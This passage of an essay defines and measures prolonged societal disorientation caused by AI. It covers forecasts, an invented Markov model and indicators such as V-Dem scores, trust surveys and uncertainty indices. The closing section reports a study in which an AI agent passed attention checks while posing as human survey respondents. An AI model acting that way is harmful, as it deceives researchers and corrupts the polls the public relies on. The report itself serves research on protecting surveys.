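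A country in the milder condition could pass the planning test. Its government would keep to its budget and its courts would rule consistently, even though its citizens no longer had much say in either. So disorientation is not a necessary step towards existential catastrophe, and a planner who watched only for turmoil would miss this route.

Disorientation can also end badly. People who have lived through ten years of contradictory rules might gladly hand administration over to AI systems that apply one set of rules consistently. Bales mentions a similar sequence, in which AI first weakens some states and authoritarians then use that weakness to seize power and build very strong states.

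The early years of disempowerment might still be disorienting. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in human skills as soon as tasks look likely to be automated, before AI can fully do them. They also present a simplified model in which wages rise early in the transition and collapse before automation is complete, so a student who chose a career based on the rising wages would have chosen badly.

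### How long it could last

If AI progress is very fast, disorientation may not have time to become prolonged. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence within about a year. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", a 2025 paper by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. On schedules like these, a college would barely have time to close and reopen its radiography course before it was clear whether radiographers were still needed.

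Kokotajlo still expects superintelligence in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode from late November (Patel, 2026). He sees a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, who debated him, puts that chance at around 20 per cent and gives 2040 as a median date for full automation.

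Erdil's figures allow ample time for prolonged disorientation. Automation could spread for another fourteen years, and each year could change which skills are worth learning. Kokotajlo's figure allows less time, but it doesn't rule out the slower path. Two people's estimates are weak evidence about the future, but they show that informed people still disagree widely about the speed. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than he expected, including that civilisation needs a sensible plan in either case.

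Nobody can fully test the schedule of *AI 2027* until 2027 is over, but Kokotajlo made an earlier forecast in a 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call its predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say that those about social effects were, on the whole, wrong even in direction. Kokotajlo conceded the point. This is one forecaster's record, judged a few months before 2026 began, but it is a reason not to infer how long a social condition will last from how fast a technology advances. Superintelligence might end disorientation, for better or worse, or it might add to it.

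Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise the opposite doubt. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly. Inventors have to find new methods, companies have to turn these into products, and other firms then have to adopt the products. Each step can only happen so fast, so the big economic and social effects should take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities. If they are right, the supposed disorientation might be no more than a long adjustment of a familiar kind.

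Their later work gives some support to the slow view. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper they co-wrote that proposes developers measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind. This matters for adoption because a hospital can't easily use an agent that is usually right about prescriptions but fails unpredictably.

Narayanan has also qualified the view. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own design. The 2025 guide had applied the framework even to self-improving AI, so this looks like a small concession. He is not very worried about such a discontinuity, because he thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone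 out of work. In October, The Ezra Klein Show invited him on to explain why AI might be similar enough to past revolutionary technologies to give people a road map (*Intelligence Isn't Power*, 2026).

But people can't necessarily plan around slow change. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that "normal" does not mean predictable. They think AI's social effects in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even considering only the spread of abilities that AI already had in 2025. Many professional courses take about that long, so their view comes close to implying that students can't plan reliably.

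In the keynote, Narayanan told AI researchers that they already face a choice between two plans. Those who expect AI to replace them within a few years have a reason to make money quickly, before their skills lose their value. Those who expect AI to amplify their abilities should spend the same years building skills. He recommends building skills but accepts that not everyone will agree. Many well-informed people in one profession are therefore making opposite plans for the same few years, and some of them must be wrong. AI researchers are an unusual group, though, and their case may not represent society as a whole.

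There is also evidence against widespread disorientation. Many people predicted AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that this had not happened. Shared knowledge seems to have held up better in elections than people feared.

As of December 2026, events have not refuted either the fast view or the slow one. Fast progress could cut disorientation short, while slow adoption would probably make it milder but could also spread it over decades.

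### A worked example with invented numbers

A small model can show whether disorientation might deserve its own category even if the objection is right and it is only a stage. The model is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of conditions and the chances of moving between them in one step, here a year. Those chances depend only on society's current condition, not on how long it has lasted or what came before.

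All the numbers are invented. They show how the reasoning works and are not forecasts.

| Condition this year | Order next year | Disorientation next year | Catastrophe next year | Flourishing next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Disorientation | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The model treats catastrophe and flourishing as endpoints, which for catastrophe strictly fits only the existential kind.

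Each year, a disoriented society has a chance of 0.08 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.13 of leaving that state, so the average spell of disorientation lasts 1/0.13, or 7.7, years. A spell lasts at least five years, and so would count as prolonged, if the society remains disoriented at each of the first four yearly steps. The chance of that is 0.87⁴, or 57 per cent.

The total time in disorientation takes two equations. Let A be the expected number of years in ordinary order, and B the expected number in disorientation, for a society that starts in order. Apart from the starting year, each year in order follows either another year in order or a year in disorientation. The same goes for years in disorientation, except that there is no starting year to add:

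A = 1 + 0.90A + 0.08B

B = 0.07A + 0.87B

The equation for B gives B = (0.07/0.13)A, or about 0.54A. Substituting this into the equation for A gives about 17.6 years in order and 9.5 in disorientation. The 9.5-year average is longer than the mean spell because some societies recover and then relapse, even though it includes the 30 per cent of cases in which society reaches an endpoint without ever becoming disoriented.

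The chance of ending in catastrophe is the sum, over both conditions, of the expected years in each condition multiplied by the yearly chance of catastrophe in that condition. Ordinary order contributes 17.57 × 0.01, or about 0.176, and disorientation contributes 9.46 × 0.03, or about 0.284. The total is 46 per cent. About 62 per cent of that total comes from disorientation, although society spends only about a third of its time in that condition.

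If a government halved the yearly chance of catastrophe during disorientation, from 0.03 to 0.015, and society stayed disoriented whenever a catastrophe was averted, the overall chance of catastrophe would fall from 46 to 37 per cent. Halving the yearly chance during ordinary order instead, from 0.01 to 0.005, would lower the overall chance only to 41 per cent. A planner who merged the two conditions into "no catastrophe yet" would see an average risk of 1.7 per cent a year. That figure overstates the risk during order and understates it during disorientation, so the planner could not use it to compare the two policies.

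The comparison favours action during disorientation because halving a 3 per cent risk removes more than halving a 1 per cent risk. If each policy instead cut the risk by half a percentage point, acting in ordinary order would help more, because society spends more years in that condition. But a planner would still have to distinguish the two conditions to work that out.

So a stage can deserve its own category if it lasts and if it changes what follows. If the yearly chance of catastrophe in disorientation were 0.01, the same as in ordinary order, the overall chance would be exactly one third, however long the spells lasted. Disorientation would then matter only for what people suffered during it. Doctors diagnose high blood pressure as a separate condition for similar reasons. It does most of its harm through strokes and heart attacks, but patients have it for years and treating it changes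 their risk.

The model also shows why a short stage could still matter. If faster change doubled every chance of leaving disorientation, the mean spell would drop to 3.8 years, below the threshold for prolonged. The overall chance of catastrophe would remain 46 per cent, because the relative chances of the different outcomes would not change.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the chances of leaving disorientation stay the same however long it lasts. A society in its twentieth year has the same 8 per cent chance of returning to order as one in its first. In reality, that chance might rise as courts build up precedents and colleges learn to run shorter courses, or fall as reserves run out and the officials who remember how to make a workable budget retire. Kasirzadeh hypothesises that danger grows as damage accumulates, and Bales's point about disaster fatigue suggests the same,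 but a constant 3 per cent cannot represent this. A planner could split disorientation into an early and a late condition with different chances, but would need evidence from past cases to estimate them.

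## How to define it so that people can agree whether it has happened

Using past cases to estimate how long disorientation lasts requires deciding which cases count and when each one began and ended. The working definition, a condition in which plans don't hold, is too loose for that. Two people could read the same newspapers about the same country and disagree about whether it met the definition.

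Economists have a similar problem with recessions. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when each one started and finished. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a recession is traditionally a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee calls these criteria depth, diffusion and duration. A definition of disorientation needs all three, and it also has to specify whose instability counts and what ends the condition. One rule that does this is:

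A country is in prolonged societal disorientation once at least two of the three domains have been beyond their thresholds for five years. The condition ends when the country goes two years in a row with no more than one domain beyond its threshold.

A single better year pauses the five-year count but doesn't reset it. The two domains can differ from year to year, since a family whose plans fail because of new laws one year and wild price swings the next is no better off than if the cause had stayed the same.

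### How deep and how widespread

A domain is beyond its threshold in a given year if most of the people who need to plan three years ahead in it can't do so reliably. Three years is roughly the length of a professional course. In each domain, the test looks like this:

- **Institutions:** The main rules on matters such as tax, hiring and schooling usually change or lose force before people have finished adapting to them.
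- **Shared knowledge:** Courts, officials and rival parties often can't settle an important public fact, by any method they all accept, in time for the decision that depends on it.
- **The economy:** Jobs, prices and incomes are so unpredictable that most households and firms can't sensibly commit to a course, a lease or a loan.

Setting one number for every country, such as an unemployment rate of 12 per cent, would be simpler, but it has a drawback that can be seen in the international famine classification. Aid organisations and intergovernmental bodies jointly run this system, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). It classifies an area as in famine when at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of young children are acutely malnourished, and hunger, alone or combined with disease, kills at least two people in every 10,000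 each day (IPC, 2024).

De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey argue in *Rethinking current famine classification* that this death rate threshold suits rural Africa better than other places. Gaza had a very low death rate before October 2023, so deaths from causes other than injury would have to rise more than twentyfold to reach the threshold. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, a six- or sevenfold rise would be enough.

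So the test in words should be the same everywhere, but analysts should compare each country's statistics with its own past. They should fix the comparison period at, say, the twenty years before the trouble began. If it moved forward every year, ten bad years would gradually become the norm, and a country could leave the category without improving. For a country with no steady period in its recent past, analysts would have only the test in words.

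People who measure poverty across several dimensions, such as health and schooling, also have to choose how many must fail. They tend to exaggerate poverty if they count everyone deprived in any one dimension, and find implausibly little if they count only people deprived in all of them.

Requiring two domains out of three is a compromise, but it also has a practical basis. When one domain fails, people can often get by on the other two. A radiographer who loses her job in a country with stable laws and trusted statistics can look up which professions are hiring and rely on her unemployment benefit while she retrains. She can't rely on that benefit if its rules also change every few months. Requiring all three domains would exclude a country where incomes rise steadily while laws and agreed facts break down, and Durkheim's findings about booms are a reason to include it.

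The IPC is stricter, since a famine has to pass all three thresholds. In October 2026, the International Rescue Committee's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* reported child malnutrition above the famine threshold in two camps in South Darfur, while the latest IPC alert described a growing risk of famine. But data are often missing where famine is most likely, so the IPC accepts "reasonable evidence", meaning that an area has clearly reached two thresholds and analysts judge that it has probably reached the third. Because this exception is meant for missing data, it doesn't directly support a rule that two domains are enough.

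A rule that requires every measure can be held up by one that is missing. By late July 2025, Gaza had passed the famine thresholds for food and malnutrition, but according to the NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza*, the lack of robust mortality data delayed a formal finding. De Zwarte and colleagues warn that requiring all three thresholds encourages authorities to restrict access to data or manipulate it. A government that wanted to avoid the label "disoriented" might likewise stop publishing employment figures, though it might have to hide much more under a two-of-three rule.

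One statistic will rarely settle whether a domain is beyond its threshold, so somebody still has to judge. The IPC uses "convergence of evidence", which its *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) describes. Analysts from different organisations and disciplines weigh all the evidence for its content and reliability and try to reach agreement. Four to six independent experts then review any finding of famine before its release. After criticism of the Gaza finding, *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) defended this approach. Collecting data in a war is dangerous and irregular, so analysts have to interpret several factors together. A disorientation panel could work the same way and record each domain every year as clearly beyond its threshold, probably beyond it, or within it.

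The NBER committee makes the whole decision by judgement, without a fixed formula. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* describes depth, diffusion and duration as "somewhat interchangeable". This is why the committee counted the downturn of early 2020 as a recession even though it lasted only two months, since it was so deep and widespread.

Greater severity shouldn't make up for a shorter duration in the definition of disorientation. Two years of extreme turmoil is a crisis, and governments already have emergency plans for crises but are much less likely to have a plan for the sixth year. Forecasters also need to know in advance what will count. The panel should therefore use judgement within each domain, but the required number of domains and years should stay fixed.

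### How long, for whom and until when

The five-year threshold is a convention, also used by the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, which calls a refugee situation protracted after five years in exile. UNHCR's *Global Trends Report 2025* (2026) puts 70 per cent of refugees and people in similar positions in that category at the end of 2025. An older UNHCR paper, which counted only groups of at least 25,000 people, called its version a "crude measure". The argument for using five years here is that it is longer than most professional courses and parliamentary terms, so people can't just wait for the disorientation to pass. It is also far longer than a normal recession. American contractions averaged 10.3 months between 1945 and 2020, according to the NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions*.

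A three-year threshold would count the aftermath of many ordinary crises as prolonged. A ten-year threshold would exclude those, but by the time a panel could confirm a case, the finding would interest mainly historians. If a spell began in January 2027 and continued without a better year, the panel could confirm it as prolonged at the start of 2030 under a three-year rule, 2032 under a five-year rule and 2037 under a ten-year rule.

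The choice of threshold also greatly affects the count. In the previous section's invented model, where 57 per cent of spells last at least five years, about 76 per cent last at least three and 29 per cent at least ten. Raising the threshold from three years to ten would therefore exclude more than half of the cases previously counted.

The population is normally a country, because national governments make most of the laws and budgets that people plan around. But a small group can be badly affected without much change in the national figures. The IPC deals with this by classifying households separately from areas, so a household can be in "catastrophe", its worst phase, while the surrounding area isn't in famine. Similarly, illustrators might be disoriented for ten years while life stays steady for nearly everyone else in the country. A panel should report that as disorientation among illustrators.

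The disorientation test is met only when most of the people who have to plan can't do so, a higher share than the IPC's threshold of a fifth of households in extreme want. The higher share is defensible because in almost any modern country, a fifth of people probably can't plan three years ahead. A claim about the whole world needs its own wording, such as that countries containing half the world's people meet the test in the same year.

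Recovery has to last two years because short improvements often don't hold. The IPC Famine Review Committee describes a recurring cycle in Gaza. Restrictions on supplies made hunger worse, an alert followed, more supplies came in, and malnutrition eased slightly. A few months later, supplies shrank again. The NBER committee counted the American downturns that began in 1980 and 1981 as two recessions rather than one, partly because major indicators had bounced back in between. A fixed two-year rule is cruder than the committee's judgement, and nobody can confirm the end of disorientation until two years afterwards. But the committee has also been slow, taking between 8 and 21 months to announce that a recession was over.

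Disorientation also ends differently from a recession. A recession ends when activity stops falling, however low it is. American payroll employment didn't pass its previous peak until May 2014, almost five years after the trough of June 2009, yet the committee counts those years as an expansion. Disorientation depends on how unstable things are, so a country that is getting steadier remains disoriented if its people still can't plan. But disorientation can end while change continues at full speed. If colleges learn to teach in six-month blocks and firms write contracts that both sides can reopen, far fewer people will need a reliable three-year plan.

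### Why AI is not in the definition

The IPC manual defines acute food insecurity by its severity, "regardless of the causes, context or duration". Aid workers can therefore agree that people are starving even if they disagree about whether a drought or a blockade caused it. A definition of prolonged disorientation can leave out the cause for the same reason, but it has to include duration.

The definition should not mention AI, because people will argue for years about how much of any disorder is due to it. A panel would have to settle that argument before it could call the country disoriented, and an AI company or a government could delay the finding by disputing the cause. There would also be almost no past cases to count, since the technology is new. Some responses are also the same whatever the cause, since a college that needs shorter courses needs them whether its trouble comes from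 AI or from a debt crisis.

Causation still matters, because a government that wants to prevent disorientation has to know what to act on. After deciding whether a country has met the rule, the panel should therefore ask whether it would have done so if AI had stayed as it was in, say, 2022. Forecasters can split their estimates the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives the condition a 20 per cent chance of happening, and a 40 per cent chance that AI would be a necessary cause if it did. That forecaster gives AI-caused disorientation an 8 per cent chance. Another forecaster could reach the same 8 per cent while disagreeing completely about the two parts.

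### Where the boundaries are

A recession by itself pushes only one domain past its threshold, and rarely for as long as five years. Even the US contraction that began after August 1929 lasted only 43 months.

Countries at war are harder to classify. Some are orderly, with rationing and conscription rules that everyone understands, and wouldn't meet the definition. Others have no working budget and no agreed account of events, and people there don't know what bread will cost. These countries do meet the definition if that lasts five years and the state survives. Excluding them would make the definition depend on causes again. It is better to include them and record the war, so that anyone who wants a peacetime base rate can remove them.

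A stable dictatorship usually falls outside the category. Its citizens may be unable to check anything the government tells them, but they know the rules and can train for a job that will exist. The test is whether people can plan, and in many unjust societies they can. A dictatorship could qualify if its ruler governs by whim and keeps ruining businesses. Rapid change under steady institutions also falls outside. Jobs may come and go fast enough to push the economy past its threshold, but if courts and statistics offices still function, only one domain has failed.

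The October 2026 paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is the most useful source for separating disorientation from catastrophe. It distinguishes recoverable disruption or catastrophe from three permanent endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over the future and any realistic means of regaining it. Disorientation belongs in the recoverable category. The paper doesn't separate disruption from catastrophe within that category, so the definition must do so. The death of a tenth of humanity is a catastrophe, whatever the state of the courts and the job market. A country has collapsed if its government has lost most of its territory or most of its people can't get food and water.

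Thirty years of disorientation would be dreadful, but no length of time is enough by itself to make disorientation a permanent loss or an existential one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats duration and recoverability as separate properties, since a society might stay in a reduced condition for centuries and still be able to recover. Failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove permanence, and neither does a low estimated chance of recovery. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why restoration would remain out of reach.

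The orderly, comfortable disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't meet the rule either, though losing control in this way might leave a country much worse off in the long run than ten years of disorientation would. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes human agency separately from survival and from civilisation's capacities, and a planner should check for disempowerment separately too.

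### Five invented countries

In the table, I stands for institutions, K for shared knowledge and E for the economy. A letter means that domain was beyond its threshold that year, a dash means no domain was, and a question mark means the evidence on the economy is missing.

| Country | Year 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Prolonged disorientation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | IK | IKE | IK | IKE | IKE | IK | IKE | IK | Yes, from year 5 |
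| B | E | IE | IE | IE | E | – | – | – | No |
| C | K | K | K | K | K | K | K | K | No |
| D | IE | IE | K | IK | IK | E | IK | – | Yes, from year 7 |
| E | IE | IE | IE | IE | I? | I? | I | I | Depends on years 5 and 6 |

Country A has the disputed video and the radiography course. Country B is in a deep recession, and its parliament spends three years passing and repealing emergency banking laws. Country C is an orderly dictatorship.

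Country D is borderline because it never has more than two disoriented years in a row, so its record could be read as three short crises. It makes sense to treat the whole period as one condition because D never has two better years together and has had five disoriented years by year 7. Any three-year course that began in the first five years would have included two disoriented years. Still, a single year could change the result. If year 4 had been as good as year 3, the count would have started again, and D would not have qualified by year 8.

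Country E is borderline because its evidence is incomplete. Its institutions are unstable throughout, and its economy is clearly unstable for four years. The government then stops publishing employment and price figures until year 7, when the economy is back within its threshold. One more unstable year would bring the total to five. The panel would have to look at tax receipts, rents, electricity use and college enrolments instead. If several of these suggested continued instability, it could record a probable case. If they showed no clear pattern, it would have to say that nobody knows. The missing figures are suspicious, but they aren't evidence about the economy, because governments also cut statistics to save money.

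With a three-year threshold, every country except C would qualify, including B with its recession and banking laws. With a ten-year threshold, none would have qualified yet, not even A.

If the definition were only "a long period of social instability", all five countries would fit. Country B had a long slump, C's citizens can't trust anything they read, and E's laws keep changing. Many countries where nothing unusual had happened would also fit, because someone can always find eight years of instability in a modern society. The category would hold everything that was neither catastrophe nor flourishing. A forecaster who gave it a 90 per cent chance would seem right in all five countries. If things stayed calm, she could still argue that the instability was below the surface or hadn't started yet. Ferguson's "many years of instability" has this weakness.

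Under the five-year rule, a forecaster who said B's troubles were the start of prolonged disorientation would have been proved wrong by the end of year 6, after two years with no more than one domain beyond its threshold. A forecast made before any trouble starts would also need a deadline.

Planners could check whether people would agree about the thresholds by having two panels judge the same twenty countries without conferring. If the panels often disagreed about a domain, planners would need to rewrite its test before anyone used it in a forecast.

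## How to measure it in institutions, shared knowledge and the economy

A panel needs figures to record each year whether each domain is beyond its threshold. No statistics office publishes the share of people who can plan three years ahead. Existing measures were built for other purposes, and relying on any one of them alone would mislead the panel.

### Institutions

The best-known scores for institutions come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg in which more than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate countries on over 600 attributes. Its main measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections, and the freedoms that make them fair, with the strength of the courts, legislatures and civil liberties that limit a government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts the average country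 in 2025 at 10 per cent below the 2012 peak of 0.41, or about 0.37. Weighted by population, the average has fallen 30 per cent from its 2003 peak and is back at its 1978 level. The report counts 44 countries becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005.

None of this shows that people can't plan, because an orderly dictatorship scores near zero every year even though its citizens know the rules. The index can also lag, because experts rate the quality of elections only in election years. V-Dem recalculates the whole dataset with every release, including past years, so a panel has to download the full series each time rather than compare a new score with one from an old report.

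One indicator in the index, which covers whether laws are transparent and officials enforce them predictably, is much closer to the definition. Nord and colleagues report that it fell significantly in the United States in 2025. A panel would do better to use that indicator than the headline index.

Expert scores may also be influenced by the news that experts read. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, pointed out that expert ratings and more objective indicators show different trends, and suggested that bias among the experts might be part of the reason. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested this on 334 of V-Dem's experts, 88 per cent of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. They asked about half of them about the world first, to see whether this would make them more pessimistic about their own country.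 On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means more decline, those experts rated their country's trend at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The same prompt did make them significantly more pessimistic about local restaurants. This is some reassurance that experts treat the subject they know differently from one they don't, although the paper appeared in V-Dem's own series and only about a fifth of the experts took part.

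Counting how often governments reverse major rules would test the definition most directly. No standard index of this exists, so a panel would have to build one. The panel could list about forty main rules on tax, hiring, schooling and benefits, and record each year what share the government had changed, or a court had struck down, within three years of their taking effect. The list has to include more than statutes, because a panel that counted only acts of Congress would have recorded little change in 2025. Nord and colleagues report that the American president signed 225 executive orders that year while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters, and that one tracker listed over 600 lawsuits against the administration.

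A count of reversals also doesn't measure whether the reversals were good ideas. In OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust*, 39 per cent of people thought their government would probably change a policy that most people opposed, and 41 per cent thought this unlikely. A government that responded more to public opposition would reverse more rules. The panel should therefore also record how much notice people got, because a firm can plan for a repeal announced two years ahead but not for one announced a few days before it takes effect.

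Trust surveys are easier to find. OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports how far people in 33 member countries, most of them rich democracies, trusted their national government on a scale from 0 to 10. In late 2025, 40 per cent answered 6 or more and 43 per cent answered 4 or less. In the countries with data for all three rounds, the share answering 6 or more was 43.2 per cent in 2021, 40.8 in 2023 and 42.7 in 2025, so trust has hardly changed. The United States did not take part, but Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that 27 per cent of Americans answered 6 or more to an identical question in spring 2026.

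Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* also reports 27 per cent, but for a different question. Across 14 institutions, an average of 27 per cent of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in June 2026, one point above the record low of 2023. Republicans were 13 points more confident than Democrats. Gallup concludes that confidence now varies with who holds power. An election can therefore change the average without any change in how well the courts or schools work.

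### Why low trust can be sound

Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026) found that a median of 62 per cent of people in autocracies had confidence in their national government, compared with 47 per cent in liberal democracies. Some people in autocracies were probably afraid to answer honestly, but many were willing to criticise something, since only 47 per cent had confidence in their elections. A panel that treated trust as a sign of health would rate the governments of autocracies above those of democracies.

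Trusting an institution helps people only if the institution deserves it. In the imagined country from the first section, the finance ministry publishes a five-year budget that its own staff don't use. A builder who trusts the budget and hires forty people for a hospital it promises may go bankrupt, while one who distrusts it will wait for a signed contract. Distrust of this kind is a sound judgement of a bad institution, and it is one of the ways people get through a disoriented period.

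A panel that recorded both the useless budget and the builder's distrust would count one fault twice. Trust is more informative alongside a measure of performance. If trust falls while rules stay steady and courts rule on time, the cause may be partisanship or a scandal. The more dangerous combination is high trust and a budget nobody can rely on, which may mean people have not noticed the problem yet. The OECD survey offers some support for reading trust as a response to performance. In countries where trust had changed noticeably since 2023, the change was more closely associated with people's views of how government handles complex decisions than with their everyday dealings with it. But the trust ratings and these views come from the same questionnaires, so people who had come to dislike a government for other reasons may have rated it lower on everything.

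### Shared knowledge

Surveys can measure shared knowledge by how far political groups agree on verifiable facts. For example, a pollster could ask supporters of each party whether unemployment rose or fell last year. If 80 per cent of the government's supporters and 35 per cent of the opposition's correctly say that it fell, the gap is 45 points. No international survey series repeats the same factual questions every year, so there is no current figure for this measure.

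The gap also overstates real disagreement, because some people give the answer that favours their party instead of the one they believe. In American experiments published in 2015, John Bullock and colleagues offered small payments for correct answers and for admitting ignorance, which sharply reduced the differences between Democrats and Republicans. A panel could offer the same payments to part of its sample. It should also fix its questions before the year begins, because anyone choosing them afterwards could pick a fact already known to have split the country.

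Even a real gap may not matter for planning. If half the voters are wrong about unemployment but parliament, the courts and the central bank all use the same official figure, the decisions that depend on it still get made. The definition depends on whether courts, officials and rival parties can settle an important fact in time. A panel could check this directly by listing the year's ten most disputed public facts, such as whether a video of a minister was genuine, and recording how many had an answer that all the main parties accepted before the relevant decision was due. Ten is a small sample, and the panel would need rules for choosing the disputes, but this would match the definition more closely than any opinion poll.

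Better data exist on trust in news. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* summarises the 2026 Digital News Report of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which surveyed almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets. Only 37 per cent trusted the news, and trust fell in 29 of the markets, most steeply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru.

This figure has the same weakness as trust in government, because a reader who has caught a newspaper in several errors ought to trust it less. It also doesn't show whether people believe the same things. A country's citizens might all distrust the press and still accept its election results, or each have complete faith in their own channel and agree on little.

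### The economy

The two standard measures of economic uncertainty both count words. *World Uncertainty Index*, by Ahir, Bloom and Furceri, counts how often "uncertain" and related words appear in country reports from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, and scales the result. *Global Economic Policy Uncertainty Index*, by Baker, Bloom and Davis, takes the share of newspaper articles in each of 20 countries that discuss the economy, policy and uncertainty together, then averages the shares, weighting each country by the size of its economy. Their monthly *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States* also includes disagreement among economic forecasters and tax provisions that are about to expire. The tax measure is useful for studying disorientation because it concerns rules that people may not be able to rely on.

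| Index | Compiled by | Latest reading | Recent high |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Uncertainty Index, all countries equal | Ahir and colleagues | 47,647 (second quarter of 2026) | 56,813 (third quarter of 2025) |
| World Uncertainty Index, weighted by GDP | Ahir and colleagues | 81,872 (first quarter of 2026) | 106,862 (third quarter of 2025) |
| Global Economic Policy Uncertainty | Baker and colleagues | 242 (July 2026) | 446 (March 2026) |
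| US Economic Policy Uncertainty, monthly | Baker and colleagues | 212 (April 2026) | 267 (March 2026) |

These high numbers are weak evidence about AI. The version of the World Uncertainty Index that weights all countries equally set a record in the third quarter of 2016, just after Britain voted to leave the European Union, and came close to it again during the pandemic. It then more than doubled between the end of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, but the index only counts one word, so it doesn't identify what the analysts were uncertain about. In the spring of 2024, after more than a year of rapid progress in AI, the index was at its lowest since 2009. Analysts write about whatever worries their clients, which may be an election, a war or a pandemic unrelated to AI.

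The index can also miss a crisis. In the same version, the calmest year from 2005 to 2024 was 2008, when Lehman Brothers failed.

Other measures of uncertainty gave a milder picture of 2025. Ahir, Bloom and Furceri (2025) note in *Uncertainty about Uncertainty* that text-based measures surged, financial markets showed elevated but not extreme uncertainty, and surveys barely moved. They conclude that uncertainty was above its long-term level but below the peaks of the financial crisis and the pandemic. The IMF's *Even as Global Uncertainty Surges, Economic Sentiment Remains Positive* (2025) describes a similar split, in which policy uncertainty reached a monthly record while the tone on the economy stayed fairly positive. Firms may have found ways to carry on, or writers may have used the word "uncertainty" more because it was fashionable. The definition concerns people who have to plan, so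 a panel should give more weight to surveys of firms and households than to the words analysts use.

Word counts are noisy as well. The daily American index of Baker and colleagues stood at 195 on Friday 4 September 2026, 710 on Sunday and 264 on Tuesday. Monday was a public holiday, and newspapers publish less over a long weekend, so a handful of articles may explain most of the jump. A panel that judges whole years should use yearly averages. Keyword searches also miss many relevant articles. In *Narratives to Numbers*, Hartley (2025) trained language models on human readers' judgements, and his preferred model found nearly twice as many relevant articles as the keyword method. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) warns that a change in which newspapers supply the articles can shift the whole index.

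For jobs, a panel can measure how fast the mix of occupations changes. It compares each occupation's share of workers in two different years, adds up the changes, ignoring their signs, and halves the total. Suppose that clerks, carers and drivers make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of workers one year, and 46, 33 and 21 per cent the next. The changes are 4, 3 and 1 percentage points, which add up to 8, so the index is 4 per cent, the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, made this kind of comparison in October 2025 and found that the American mix had changed only slightly faster since the release of ChatGPT than in the early years of the internet. That finding is more than a year old, and AI agents have become far more capable since.

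The index misses changes inside an occupation, such as a radiographer's work becoming mostly checking software. It also counts predictable changes the same way as unexpected ones. If clerks' share of jobs falls by two points every year for twenty years, a school-leaver can foresee the decline. The error in official job projections would be a better measure of how well people can plan. A panel could take a government's occupational forecasts from three years ago and measure how far off they were. If the errors grew, students who had relied on those forecasts would have good reason to feel misled.

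### Lived experience

In 2016, Ali Teymoori and colleagues published a perception-of-anomie scale, a questionnaire based on Durkheim's idea of anomie. Half of its twelve statements are about the social fabric, such as whether people can trust one another and share moral standards, and half are about leadership, such as whether the government is legitimate and effective. Respondents rate their society rather than their own mood, so the scale is better suited to measuring a condition of societies than an anxiety survey would be. The researchers tried it in 28 countries, but the survey is not repeated regularly, so there is no current figure.

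The scale measures perceptions, not how well institutions work. Half of it is close to a trust survey and has the same problem with partisanship. A panel should keep it out of the domain scores and use it as a check. If the three domains looked steady but the anomie score rose for several years, the panel would have reason to ask what its other measures were missing. The panel could also add a plainer question, such as whether respondents had given up a course, a lease or an investment in the past three years because of a change they could not have foreseen.

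### How AI damages the instruments

Many of these figures come from online surveys, which AI can now fill in. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent, built for the study, that passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks and kept its invented age, income and politics consistent across its answers. Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents on average, and calculated that between 10 and 52 biased fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each.

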